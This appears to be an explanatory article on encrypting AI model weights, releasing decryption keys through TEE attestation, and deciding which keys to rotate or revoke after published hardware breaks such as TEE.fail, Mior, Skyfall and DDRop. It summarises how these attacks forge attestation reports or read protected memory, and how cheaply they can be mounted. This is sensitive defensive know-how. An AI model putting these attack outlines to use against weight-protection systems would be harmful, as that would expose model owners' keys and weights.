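# Rotating and revoking the encryption keys of AI model weights after a platform compromise

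## How model weights are encrypted and how their keys are released

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that can reach a terabyte or more. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model without its developer's consent. Some developers therefore encrypt the files and release the decryption keys only to servers whose hardware can prove that it is genuine, patched and running approved software. Researchers regularly publish ways to defeat that hardware protection. The owner of the weights then has to decide which keys to rotate (replace with new ones for future use), which to revoke (make impossible to obtain or use) and which files to encrypt again.

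### Why encrypting the disk is not enough

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, because running it means multiplying inputs by the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a single pass through a model of about 100 million parameters at several minutes. The largest current models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The decrypted weights are therefore in a server's memory at some point, and an ordinary server's administrator could copy them from there.

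That server often belongs to someone other than the model's owner. Model owners rent machines from cloud providers, and some now deliver models to their customers' own data centres so that the customers can keep their data in-house. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for such deliveries, in which the weights arrive encrypted and the customer can run the model but not read the weights. Dell and SpaceXAI use the same technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

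The case for using hardware to protect weights while a model runs is even stronger for dangerous models. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for weights, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends this hardware protection at both levels, where it is available.

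### What a trusted execution environment protects, and from whom

On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, the host software that starts virtual machines and divides the processor among them, can read and write all of their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the machine, often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects from that access and keeps secret even from the server's operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the design in AMD's server processors and notes that Intel's and Arm's designs differ mostly in naming and firmware detail.

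A small security processor on the AMD chip generates a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts the machine's private data as it leaves the chip for the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns. The hypervisor never holds the key. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from moving encrypted pages around or replacing a page with an old copy, so the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks memory accesses against it.

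This protects the weights from a rogue administrator, a hacked hypervisor and other tenants on the same server. AMD explicitly excludes several other threats. The operator can still switch the machine off, and an attacker may still infer secrets through side channels, such as timing or shared parts of the processor. Bugs in the software inside the virtual machine or in AMD's own firmware also remain exploitable. Physical attacks on the running hardware are out of scope too, so the design has to trust whoever controls the building. That is an odd assumption in a cloud, where the same company usually runs the hypervisor, which the design does not trust. The assumption is even weaker when the weights go to a customer's premises, because the party that must not read them may have the server in its own machine room. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes side channels and physical attacks.

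Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to extend beyond the CPU. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have their own confidential mode. In the two-TEE arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU, whose TEE decrypts them for use. The weights are therefore unencrypted inside both TEEs, but the file's key stays in the CPU's TEE.

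### Attestation reports and security versions

Memory encryption alone gives a model owner no reason to send a key, because an operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was protected. Attestation provides the missing evidence. The security processor produces a report of about one kilobyte on what is running and signs it with the chip's attestation key. The following parts of an AMD report matter for key release.

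| Part of the report | What it holds | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the virtual machine's starting memory, built up page by page | Compares it with the fingerprint of the approved image |
| Policy and platform flags | Settings such as whether the host may debug the virtual machine | Refuses debugging; requires chosen protections to be on |
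| TCB versions | Version numbers of firmware and microcode | Requires a minimum |
| Chip ID | A value unique to one processor | Uses it to fetch that chip's certificate from AMD |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses | Looks for its own fresh random challenge, or the hash of a public key |
| Signature | A signature by the attestation key over all the rest | Follows a chain of certificates back to AMD's root key |

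Changing one byte of the image, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the measurement. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is any good. It also covers only the moment of launch, so if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine an hour later, the earlier report remains valid.

The version numbers refer to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is the hardware, firmware and microcode that must work correctly for the TEE's protection to hold. Each component that AMD can update has a security version number, which AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. On Milan and Genoa, AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, one 64-bit field contains four of these numbers, one each for the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode.

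The report contains this field four times. The *current* value describes what is running now, and the *launch* value describes what was running when the virtual machine started. The machine cannot be rolled back below the *committed* value. The chip derived its signing key from the *reported* value, which can lag behind the current value after an update while AMD makes new certificates available. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set their minimum on the reported value. They also warn that an operator can return to older firmware that is not below the committed value.

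AMD ties each chip's attestation key to its firmware versions. The chip computes the key with a one-way function from those versions and from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon. The key therefore changes with each firmware update, and the design is meant to prevent anyone from using the key for one version to compute the key for another. On Milan processors, however, researchers used software alone to extract the seed behind all of a chip's attestation keys, which let them forge reports for any version they chose.

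### How an owner encrypts a weight file

The standard method for encrypting model weights is envelope encryption, in which the owner encrypts the weight file with one key and then encrypts that key with another.

1. Generate a random 256-bit data key.
2. Split the file into chunks of equal size, for example 4 MiB, with a shorter one at the end.
3. Encrypt each chunk under the data key with an authenticated cipher, usually AES-GCM. The cipher takes the key, the chunk, a nonce (a value that must not repeat under the same key) and, optionally, some additional data that stays readable. It returns a ciphertext as long as the chunk and a 16-byte tag. If anyone alters the ciphertext or the additional data, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.
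4. Wrap the data key, which means encrypting it under a master key that stays inside a key management service (KMS) or a tamper-resistant hardware module. Store the wrapped key beside the file.

The weights file is encrypted in chunks using AES-GCM with a data key. Each chunk has its own nonce and additional authenticated data, and its ciphertext is stored with an authentication tag. The data key is then encrypted, or wrapped, using AES-GCM with a master key and a separate nonce. The wrapped key can be stored safely next to the data because the master key protects it, as the cloud provider AWS points out. The owner can also change the master key without rewriting the file.

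Large weight files must be encrypted in chunks because AES-GCM limits how much data one nonce can cover. The cipher encrypts the nonce together with a 32-bit counter to produce a stream of 16-byte blocks, which it combines with the data. Two of the 2³² counter values are not available for data, so one nonce covers at most (2³² − 2) × 128 = 2³⁹ − 256 bits. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, converts this to 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or 32 bytes less than 64 GiB, correcting a one-byte error in an internet specification of the cipher. Beyond this limit, the counter would wrap round and the stream would repeat. A terabyte file therefore needs at least 15 separate encryptions. In practice, owners choose much smaller chunks so that a server can decrypt many at once and check each one before using it.

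Every chunk needs its own nonce. An Internet Research Task Force draft on cipher limits allows an AES-GCM key and nonce to be used together only once. If two chunks were encrypted with the same pair, both would be mixed with the same keystream, and an attacker could cancel it out by combining the encrypted chunks.

When the file is split into chunks, each tag authenticates only its own chunk. If every chunk is stored with its nonce and tag, an attacker with write access to the storage could swap two chunks, or substitute one from an older version under the same key, and every tag would still match. The remedy is to include the chunk's identity in the additional data. In Apache Iceberg's *AES GCM Stream file format extension*, written for large data tables, the additional data of each block is the file's ID followed by the block's number, so a block in the wrong place or from the wrong file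 fails its check. Deleting the last few blocks would still go unnoticed, so Iceberg's readers must take the file's length from a trusted source, such as signed metadata, and not from the file system. *SAFE* (2026), a draft for a general encrypted file format, addresses the same attack by marking the final block as final in its additional data.

A 1 TB file (10¹² bytes) split into 4 MiB chunks (4,194,304 bytes each) has 238,419 chunks. Storing a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each chunk adds about 6.7 MB, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of the file's size. The wrapped data key takes 60 bytes, 32 for the key and 28 for its own nonce and tag. Services add a little to this. For example, AWS includes a 128-bit random value, which its KMS uses to derive a fresh key for each wrapping.

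CryptoTensors, a format that Zhu and colleagues introduced, applies these ideas to model files by extending Safetensors, the format of many openly available models. It wraps data keys under a master key as above, but gives each tensor (roughly, each weight matrix) its own data key. Encrypting all 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, added 178 KB to the file, or about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor. The first version of the format encrypted each tensor whole, which works as long as no tensor comes near 64 GiB. The current CryptoTensors software also has a second version that splits tensors into chunks, 2 MiB by default.

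CryptoTensors protects against reordering differently from Iceberg. According to its source code, the software derives each chunk's nonce from a random starting value and the chunk's position, and stores the tags as an ordered list in the file's header, which the owner digitally signs. If a chunk is in the wrong position, the software checks it with the wrong nonce and tag, and the check fails. However, the signature does not show whether a file is the newest version. An attacker who restores a complete old file also restores its valid signature, so the loader needs an outside record of which version to expect.

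The header stays readable so that existing software can find and load individual tensors, but this also lets anyone with the file see the tensors' names and shapes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an owner may want to keep a model's architecture confidential, and an owner who does would have to encrypt the header too.

### How a server obtains the key

NVIDIA's reference architecture divides the work among several parties. The *model provider* owns the weights, builds the virtual machine image and writes the policy for releasing keys. The *platform operator* runs the physical servers and is trusted to keep the service available, but it receives neither keys nor readable weights. A *key-release authority* maintains the list of acceptable measurements and enforces the provider's policy. The *confidential-computing software provider* supplies the program that collects evidence inside the virtual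 machine. The *enterprise data owner*, normally the customer, decides what data goes in and where the answers go. Application developers and end users only send requests.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* documents a version that uses two products from the security company Fortanix. Confidential Computing Manager checks the evidence, and Data Security Manager stores and releases the keys. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, provides the host software. NVIDIA validated the combination on Dell servers, each with two AMD EPYC processors and eight Blackwell GPUs.

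In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider signs the image, encrypts the weights, and deposits the keys and the release policy with the KMS before any server starts. The platform operator then launches the virtual machine from that image, with the GPUs in confidential mode. At this stage the machine can access the weights only in encrypted form.

The verifier, here the Fortanix manager, sends a fresh nonce as a challenge. Like the cipher's nonce, it must never repeat. The program inside the virtual machine gathers the CPU's attestation report, the corresponding evidence from the GPUs and the measurements of its own software, and sends them back bound to that nonce, so a recorded old response would contain the wrong one. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and rejects it if the firmware or software does not match, a security feature is off,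 the vendor has revoked a certificate in the chain, or the GPU is in an unapproved state.

If the evidence passes, the Key Broker Service, the part of the KMS that handles key requests, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel. In a design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for this transfer, the virtual machine creates a temporary key pair, includes the public key in its signed evidence, and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the temporary public key, so only the virtual machine that produced the evidence can decrypt it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, loads them onto the GPUs and starts accepting requests.

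In this design the master key never leaves the KMS. In CryptoTensors, the key service instead returns the master key itself after the policy check, and the loader on the server unwraps the data keys. The server can then open every file whose data keys the owner wrapped under the same master key, so a leak from one server may expose far more than the model it was running.

Anyone who can edit the release policy can bypass all of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account on AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and changes the policy on the master key to allow decryption without a TEE. Running the KMS on the owner's machines prevents this attack, but the owner then has the difficult tasks of building a secure key service and checking attestation evidence correctly. A third option is to run the KMS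 inside the TEE so that the key never exists outside protected hardware, which is in effect what RAND requires for SL4 and SL5. For all three options, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they also advise keeping the service offline except when a server needs a key.

### The encrypted file, the key and the decrypted weights

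An attacker who compromises the platform may obtain the encrypted file, the key or the decrypted weights, and the owner's options differ in each case.

The encrypted file is useless without its key, as long as the cipher holds. Zhu and colleagues consider it safe to distribute through public model hubs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept ordinary cloud storage for it. Copies are therefore likely to exist in many places, and an owner cannot assume that an attacker lacks one. An attacker who has a copy can keep it for years in case they obtain a key.

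Anyone with the unwrapped data key and a copy of the file it encrypts can recover the complete weights on an ordinary computer, without a TEE, attestation or a KMS request that could be logged. If the data key is still wrapped, they also need either the master key or a way to get the KMS to unwrap it.

Someone who holds the decrypted weights needs neither the encrypted file nor its key, so rotating or revoking keys does not affect that copy. Getting the weights out of a data centre is harder than stealing a key, though, because a terabyte takes over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, while a 32-byte key fits in a single network packet.

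## Working out what a published break could have exposed

When researchers publish a break, the owner of the weights needs to list the data keys and master keys that someone could have obtained by using it. Omitting a stolen key leaves it in use, but listing too many keys may lead the owner to take models offline and re-encrypt terabytes of files unnecessarily.

The owner uses two records to list what the break could have exposed. The key service's log should show which key went to which chip, when, and with what firmware versions. The release policies set out what a server must prove to get each key. Depending on the attack, the owner searches the log or reads the policies.

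### Four questions to ask

1. Does the attack read a TEE's memory, forge attestation reports or extract an attestation key? Reading memory endangers the keys that the attacked machine held. Forging reports endangers every key whose policy would accept the forgery. An extracted attestation key has the same effect, and the attacker can go on using it after the machine is switched off.
2. Does the attack need physical access, or only control of the host? If control of the host is enough, every server that someone else administers is a candidate. If the attacker has to touch the hardware, the owner may be able to drop some servers from the list.
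3. Can firmware fix it? If so, a server stops adding keys to the list on the day it gets the fix. If not, every later release to that type of hardware adds another key.
4. Which chips did the flaw affect, and over what period? The answer removes unaffected models of chip, and releases made before the exposure began or after it ended.

### Reading one machine's memory and forging a report

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, lets an attacker read data but not change it. *SKYFALL* explains that software controlling an AMD host can sample data left in the processor's cache, including data from a protected virtual machine. The team recovered a virtual machine's saved register values and a disk-encryption key, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). To capture the key, the researchers changed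 the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could get the same timing with a known technique.

A leak of a few registers' worth of data can expose the key to a terabyte of weights, because a data key is only 32 bytes long. A server has to load that key into the processor to decrypt a weight file, just as it would to decrypt a disk. After Skyfall, an owner would therefore search the log for every key released to an affected AMD server.

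XCA's *Mior* (2026), published the same week by another ETH Zurich team, describes an attack that also lets a malicious host forge reports. The host interferes with an AMD server's start-up so that the table of memory ownership is left partly unprotected. In one test, the team switched on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and could read and write that machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the chip signed reports that described the harmless image.

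The first test concerns the risk to keys already on the server, and the second concerns the risk to keys that have never been there. An attacker can obtain those keys by starting their own virtual machine and presenting a report that describes the owner's approved image, after which they receive the key directly. Checking the measurement doesn't help, because the attacker has falsified it.

Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), its equivalent of AMD's SEV-SNP, has suffered a similar pair of attacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and drops chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. TDX encrypts memory but cannot check that the contents are the latest. The team used this to put another tenant's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the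 original data, which left its attestation status unchanged. They also overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that it passed attestation as a trusted one.

TDX has two integrity modes. The debug attack works only in the default mode, but the forged measurement also works in the stronger one. An owner whose servers all ran in the stronger mode could remove from the list the keys suspected because of the debug attack, but not those an attacker could have obtained with a forged measurement.

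In DDRop and Mior, a genuine chip signs a false statement, so the attacker needs the manipulated server for each forgery. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, removes that limit. Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and recovered the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. Reports from TDX and from SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, depend on this key. The server was fully updated, and Intel's attestation gave it the top status, "UpToDate". With the key, the team could sign reports for software running outside any TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

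On AMD, Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine by reading its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root attestation seed from AMD's Milan processors, which is closer to what Chuang and colleagues did on Intel.

Suppose an owner has twelve models, each encrypted under its own data key, and lets one customer run one of them on the customer's own server. If the customer can read that server's memory, only that model's key is suspect. If the customer can forge reports, and all twelve policies require only a genuine chip, recent firmware and an approved image, then all twelve keys are suspect, including those of models that have never left the owner's buildings. If the customer has extracted the attestation key, all twelve keys remain suspect even after the server goes back to the owner.

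Fewer model keys could have been exposed if each key's release policy also lists the chips that may receive it, a defence that Chuang and colleagues suggest. A forged report still identifies the chip whose key signed it, and in this example the customer's chip would be on the list for only one model. The identity check in NVIDIA's key-release process can also rule out some model keys, provided the attacker could not have taken the necessary credentials from the same compromised machine.

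Reading memory on one machine can also expose more than that machine's own keys. Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators share one master key inside SGX enclaves, has been broken both by forging a report and by reading a key from memory. WireTap, an attack on older DDR4 memory from September 2025, used a forged report to join the network's test version and received its secret seed. Without forging a report, Chuang and colleagues read one node's private key out of its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. Owners who use CryptoTensors have the same problem, because its key service sends the master key to the server.

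GPU attestation does not compensate for a broken CPU TEE. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's checks while running workloads with no TEE protection. In the two-TEE arrangement described earlier, the CPU's TEE holds the file's key, so an attacker does not need to break the GPU to get it.

An attacker with a forged report still has to request the key from the key service, and the log should record that request as a release that the owner can't match to any server it meant to start. The owner can therefore use the log to narrow the list of keys that may have been stolen. An attacker who reads a key from memory makes no request, so the log shows only which keys could have been stolen that way.

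### When the connection is at fault

An attacker may also obtain a key without breaking any chip. Attested TLS extends TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, with attestation evidence that lets a client check that the server is a genuine TEE. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such a connection, so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised machine (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). None of the seven tested methods of cryptographically tying the evidence to the connection prevented this. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

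For weights, the "client" is the key service and the data it sends is the key. To list what could have been exposed, the owner has to find out which software carried the keys, since when, and whether anything besides the connection protected them. Chip models and firmware versions help little with this. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the KMS encrypts the data key to a public key inside the signed evidence. If the encrypted key is diverted to the wrong recipient, that recipient should be unable to decrypt it, but after seven failed bindings an owner would be wise to have the exact protocol checked.

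### Who could have carried out the attack

Skyfall needs control of the hypervisor. Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. Servers that run AI models usually have several such devices. A cloud provider controls all of this on every machine it rents out, and so does a customer that keeps the server in its own building. An intruder who has taken over the provider's management systems might control it too. For attacks of this kind, the list should include every affected server that the owner doesn't administer.

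The equipment for a physical attack now costs far less than it did when such attacks seemed expensive enough to ignore. Earlier work estimated that a device for recording memory traffic cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research. DDRop is also harder to notice because it runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier devices for DDR5 had to slow the memory down. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest in software.

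An attacker therefore needs only one short visit to the server, which could have happened long ago. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as possible routes. An owner who wants to rule out a physical attack on a particular server has to account for who had access to it throughout its history, including before it was installed.

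Guards and locked racks protect the servers inside a building from memory reading, but they don't prevent forged reports if the release policy accepts any genuine chip, because an attacker can buy a server and work on it at home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a TDX report from Google's cloud carries no Google signature showing that the machine is in a Google data centre, and that the published firmware would produce an identical-looking report in a basement lab. Microsoft's Azure supplies a certificate chain showing that a machine runs in Azure. An owner who relies on a provider's physical security therefore needs to check whether the release policy ever required proof that the machine was running in that provider's cloud.

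### Whether a fix exists and when exposure ended

TEE.fail has no firmware fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and the earlier Battering RAM attack on DDR4 memory to encryption that, under a given key, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Fixing this requires changing the processor's encryption engine, which Intel told Chuang and colleagues a microcode update could not do. The version of SGX on Intel's older chips for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Keys released to current servers in the future will therefore be as exposed as those already released.

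Intel has released updates to fix three vulnerabilities in its TDX module, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines. Its own staff found the vulnerabilities, and it published them on 11 August in advisory INTEL-SA-01436 (Intel, 2026). Exploiting any of them requires privileged access to the host and a complex attack. They affect module versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6.

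One of the three flaws only lets an attacker crash the system, so it exposes no keys. Another lets an attacker obtain sensitive information that the module stores insecurely. The most severe, rated 7.0 out of 10, involves faulty authentication and can have a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. Intel doesn't specify which secrets are exposed or whether an attacker could forge a report. When an advisory is this vague, it is safer to suspect all keys released to affected servers and to treat forgery as possible until Intel or an independent researcher rules it out.

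A machine's exposure ends when it is running the fix. Fixes reach servers in stages, so an owner can't take that date from a bulletin. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to deliver the wider platform firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, and customers then have to get the BIOS update from their server maker.

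The period of possible exposure can start earlier than it first appears. Skyfall builds on a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes for them, so an owner who took patched servers off the list in 2025 has to put them back. Mior reports that its attack works on firmware from both before and after AMD fixed Fabricked, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers.

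Untested chips should also stay on the list. The team ran Mior on only one processor, an AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them because it had no equipment that let it change their BIOS.

Severity scores are a poor way to decide which bulletins to read. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* and scored it as having no effect on confidentiality. But Fabricked corrupted the same memory-ownership table as Mior, which exposed whole virtual machines. XCA also describes Staleus, a related attack that lets a hypervisor turn on debugging and read a protected machine's memory. Several such attacks appeared in one year, so owners need a standing procedure for working out what each one could have exposed.

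### Six disclosures compared

The last column assumes that release policies accept any genuine chip with approved firmware and software.

| Break and date | Hardware | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Response | Keys to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Physical, plus control of the host | Intel attestation keys; secrets from memory on Intel and AMD | Both vendors call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix | Intel: all keys the policies would release. AMD: keys on attacked servers |
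| Attested-TLS diversion, July 2026 | Any TEE reached through an affected protocol | Ability to divert the connection to a compromised machine | Data meant for the verified server | CVE-2026-33697, rated high; a standards group is adding formal verification | Keys sent with only the connection to protect them |
| INTEL-SA-01436, August 2026 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6, with older TDX modules | Privileged control of the host | Sensitive information, higher privileges or a crash | Firmware update | Keys on servers with old modules; possibly more |
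| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and server SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | One brief physical visit, plus control of the host and BIOS | On TDX, debug access and forged launch measurements; on AMD, interference with protected memory | Disclosed in coordination with Intel and AMD, which exclude physical attacks | Intel: all keys the policies would release. AMD: keys on attacked servers |
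| Mior, November 2026 | AMD Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 suspected | Control of the host and BIOS, and a plug-in device | Memory access and forged reports | SEV firmware in August; platform firmware planned for December | All keys the policies would release |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD EPYC servers | Control of the hypervisor | Samples of a virtual machine's data, including keys | Microcode in August; platform firmware planned for November | Keys used on affected servers |

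### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel both treat TEE.fail as outside the scope of their products' protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an earlier attack that required access to the motherboard. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

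The researchers reply that this excludes the adversary the technology is sold to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and the provider has physical access to the hardware. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, similarly describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. Chuang and colleagues find that, in practice, server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

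The vendors have a reasonable case. The Ritual practitioner, although critical of the industry, says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control, and considers it reasonable to rely on such measures for most purposes. Installing a device on a live server there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. The same analysis quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calling it a mistake to try to avoid trusting the host at all. Glaze sees the technology's value in making it too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to hand over customers' data.

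AMD's exclusion of physical attacks makes sense against a hacker who has taken over a provider's hypervisor from abroad. That hacker can do everything in AMD's threat model but can't open the server's case. The exclusion makes much less sense when the operator itself is hostile, because a company willing to tamper with its own BIOS would probably also tamper with the memory modules.

After a physical attack that reads memory is published, a weight owner might decide that such an attack is unlikely enough at a large cloud provider to leave most of the provider's servers off the list of possibly exposed machines. If the servers are on a customer's premises, the owner has to assume that the customer could have carried out the attack. With Mior, an owner can't exclude any servers on the grounds that a physical attack was unlikely. Mior's team points out that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand the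 attack, because AMD's own threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

An out-of-scope ruling also affects how an owner hears about a break. Intel assigned TEE.fail no CVE, the public identifier that most vulnerability-tracking tools rely on, so an owner who watches only for new CVEs would have missed the attack that endangered the most keys. A vendor may still fix an attack that it rules out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and places it outside the threat model, but still lists fixes released in December 2025.

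## Stopping key release by version, by machine or altogether

After listing the keys that a break may have exposed, the owner changes the release policy to stop the key service from releasing more of them to vulnerable hardware. The change can be as narrow as refusing one processor or as broad as refusing every request, depending mainly on what an attacker could forge. None of these changes affects a server that already holds a key.

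### Raising the minimum version on Intel

An Intel attestation report includes the security versions of a server's firmware and microcode. A verifier checks whether they are recent enough by comparing them with reference data that Intel signs and publishes through its Provisioning Certification Service. After fixing a flaw, Intel carries out a TCB recovery, in which it publishes new reference data that marks the older versions as out of date. If an owner's policy requires an up-to-date status, the minimum versions rise when the verifier loads the new data, and the owner doesn't have to edit any version numbers.

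The comparison produces one of six status values, which Intel defines in the documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service. *UpToDate* means the server has the latest patches and no known advisory applies. *OutOfDate* means the server lacks a patch from the latest recovery, and *OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded* means it also needs a change of hardware settings. The other three values are for servers that have every patch but still have a weakness. *ConfigurationNeeded* means the hardware settings must be changed, *SWHardeningNeeded* means the software inside the TEE needs a workaround, and *ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded* means both are needed.

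An owner has to decide which of these last three to accept. For several SGX flaws, Intel assigns *ConfigurationNeeded* when a server has hyper-threading on, which lets two programs share a processor core. The owner can refuse that server until its operator turns hyper-threading off. *SWHardeningNeeded* is less useful, because Intel's data can't show whether the software contains the workaround. An owner who built the image should know whether it does, and can check for that image's measurement.

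Verifiers that request "early" reference data from Intel get each set when Intel discloses the flaws, and those that request "standard" data get it 12 months later. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel warns customers that the default is "standard". Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives the early and standard release dates for the latest three recoveries.

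| Recovery | Applies to | Early data | Standard (default) data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | SGX on several processor families; TDX on one line of Xeon 6 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | SGX and TDX | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 | TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In December 2026, a verifier with default settings is therefore using reference data from August 2025, so it can give the top status to a server that lacks the February 2026 fixes. Those fixes address a race condition in the TDX module that may let an attacker gain privileges. Intel (2026) rated the advisory that includes this flaw as high severity. An owner of valuable weights should request the early data.

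Even the early data doesn't yet cover every known flaw. TCB-R 21 requires version 1.5.24 of the TDX module on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, but the flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2026 affect versions up to 1.5.28, so a server can meet the requirement and still have them. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a separate flaw in Xeon 6 processors and said it planned another TCB recovery but gave no date. A TDX report also contains a measurement of the module, so an owner who doesn't want to wait can accept only the measurement of a fixed module.

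Requesting early data is not enough if the verifier also accepts reference data from the server's operator. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) explains that Intel's old and new data were valid at the same time, and that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature could not tell them apart, so an operator could delay a patch and present the older data. This mattered little while the two versions were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months with the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months with the November 2024 recovery.

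Beekman's company, Fortanix, reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. Intel began publishing a signed list of recovery numbers in April 2025, and any verifier can now check that the number in its reference data is recent enough. Fortanix sells a product that makes this check. An owner can also use the numbers to request the data for a particular recovery between the standard and early ones.

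### How AMD ties a chip's signing key to its version

On AMD, the owner can write the minimum versions directly into the release policy. These minimums also protect against stolen attestation keys because of how the chip derives them.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* sets out the derivation on Milan processors. Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed, and each layer of updatable firmware has a security version *v* between 0 and 255. The boot ROM, the unchangeable code that starts the security processor, computes a chain of values with a one-way hash function H:

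T₂₅₅ = root seed

Tᵥ₋₁ = H(Tᵥ)

The value for version *v* is therefore the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times. For version 10, that is 245 hashes. Anyone with T₁₀ can compute the value for version 8 by hashing twice more, because T₈ = H(H(T₁₀)). To get T₁₁, they would have to find the input that hashes to T₁₀, which is infeasible with a one-way function.

Before it starts the next layer, the boot ROM locks the root seed and erases the values for newer versions. Firmware at version 10 receives T₉, from which it can compute the values for older versions, and a hash of T₁₀ with zeros in front, which is the seed for the next layer. It doesn't receive T₁₀ itself. The next layer repeats the process with its own version number, and the attestation key comes from the final seed. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys, which is why the reported version can lag behind the current one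 after an update.

If an attacker breaks into version 10 of the firmware and steals the values used to sign reports, they can sign as version 10 or older, but not as version 11. When AMD releases a fixed version 11, the owner raises the minimum version to 11, and the key service then rejects every report signed with the stolen values. The owner doesn't need to know which chip the values came from, or even that they were stolen.

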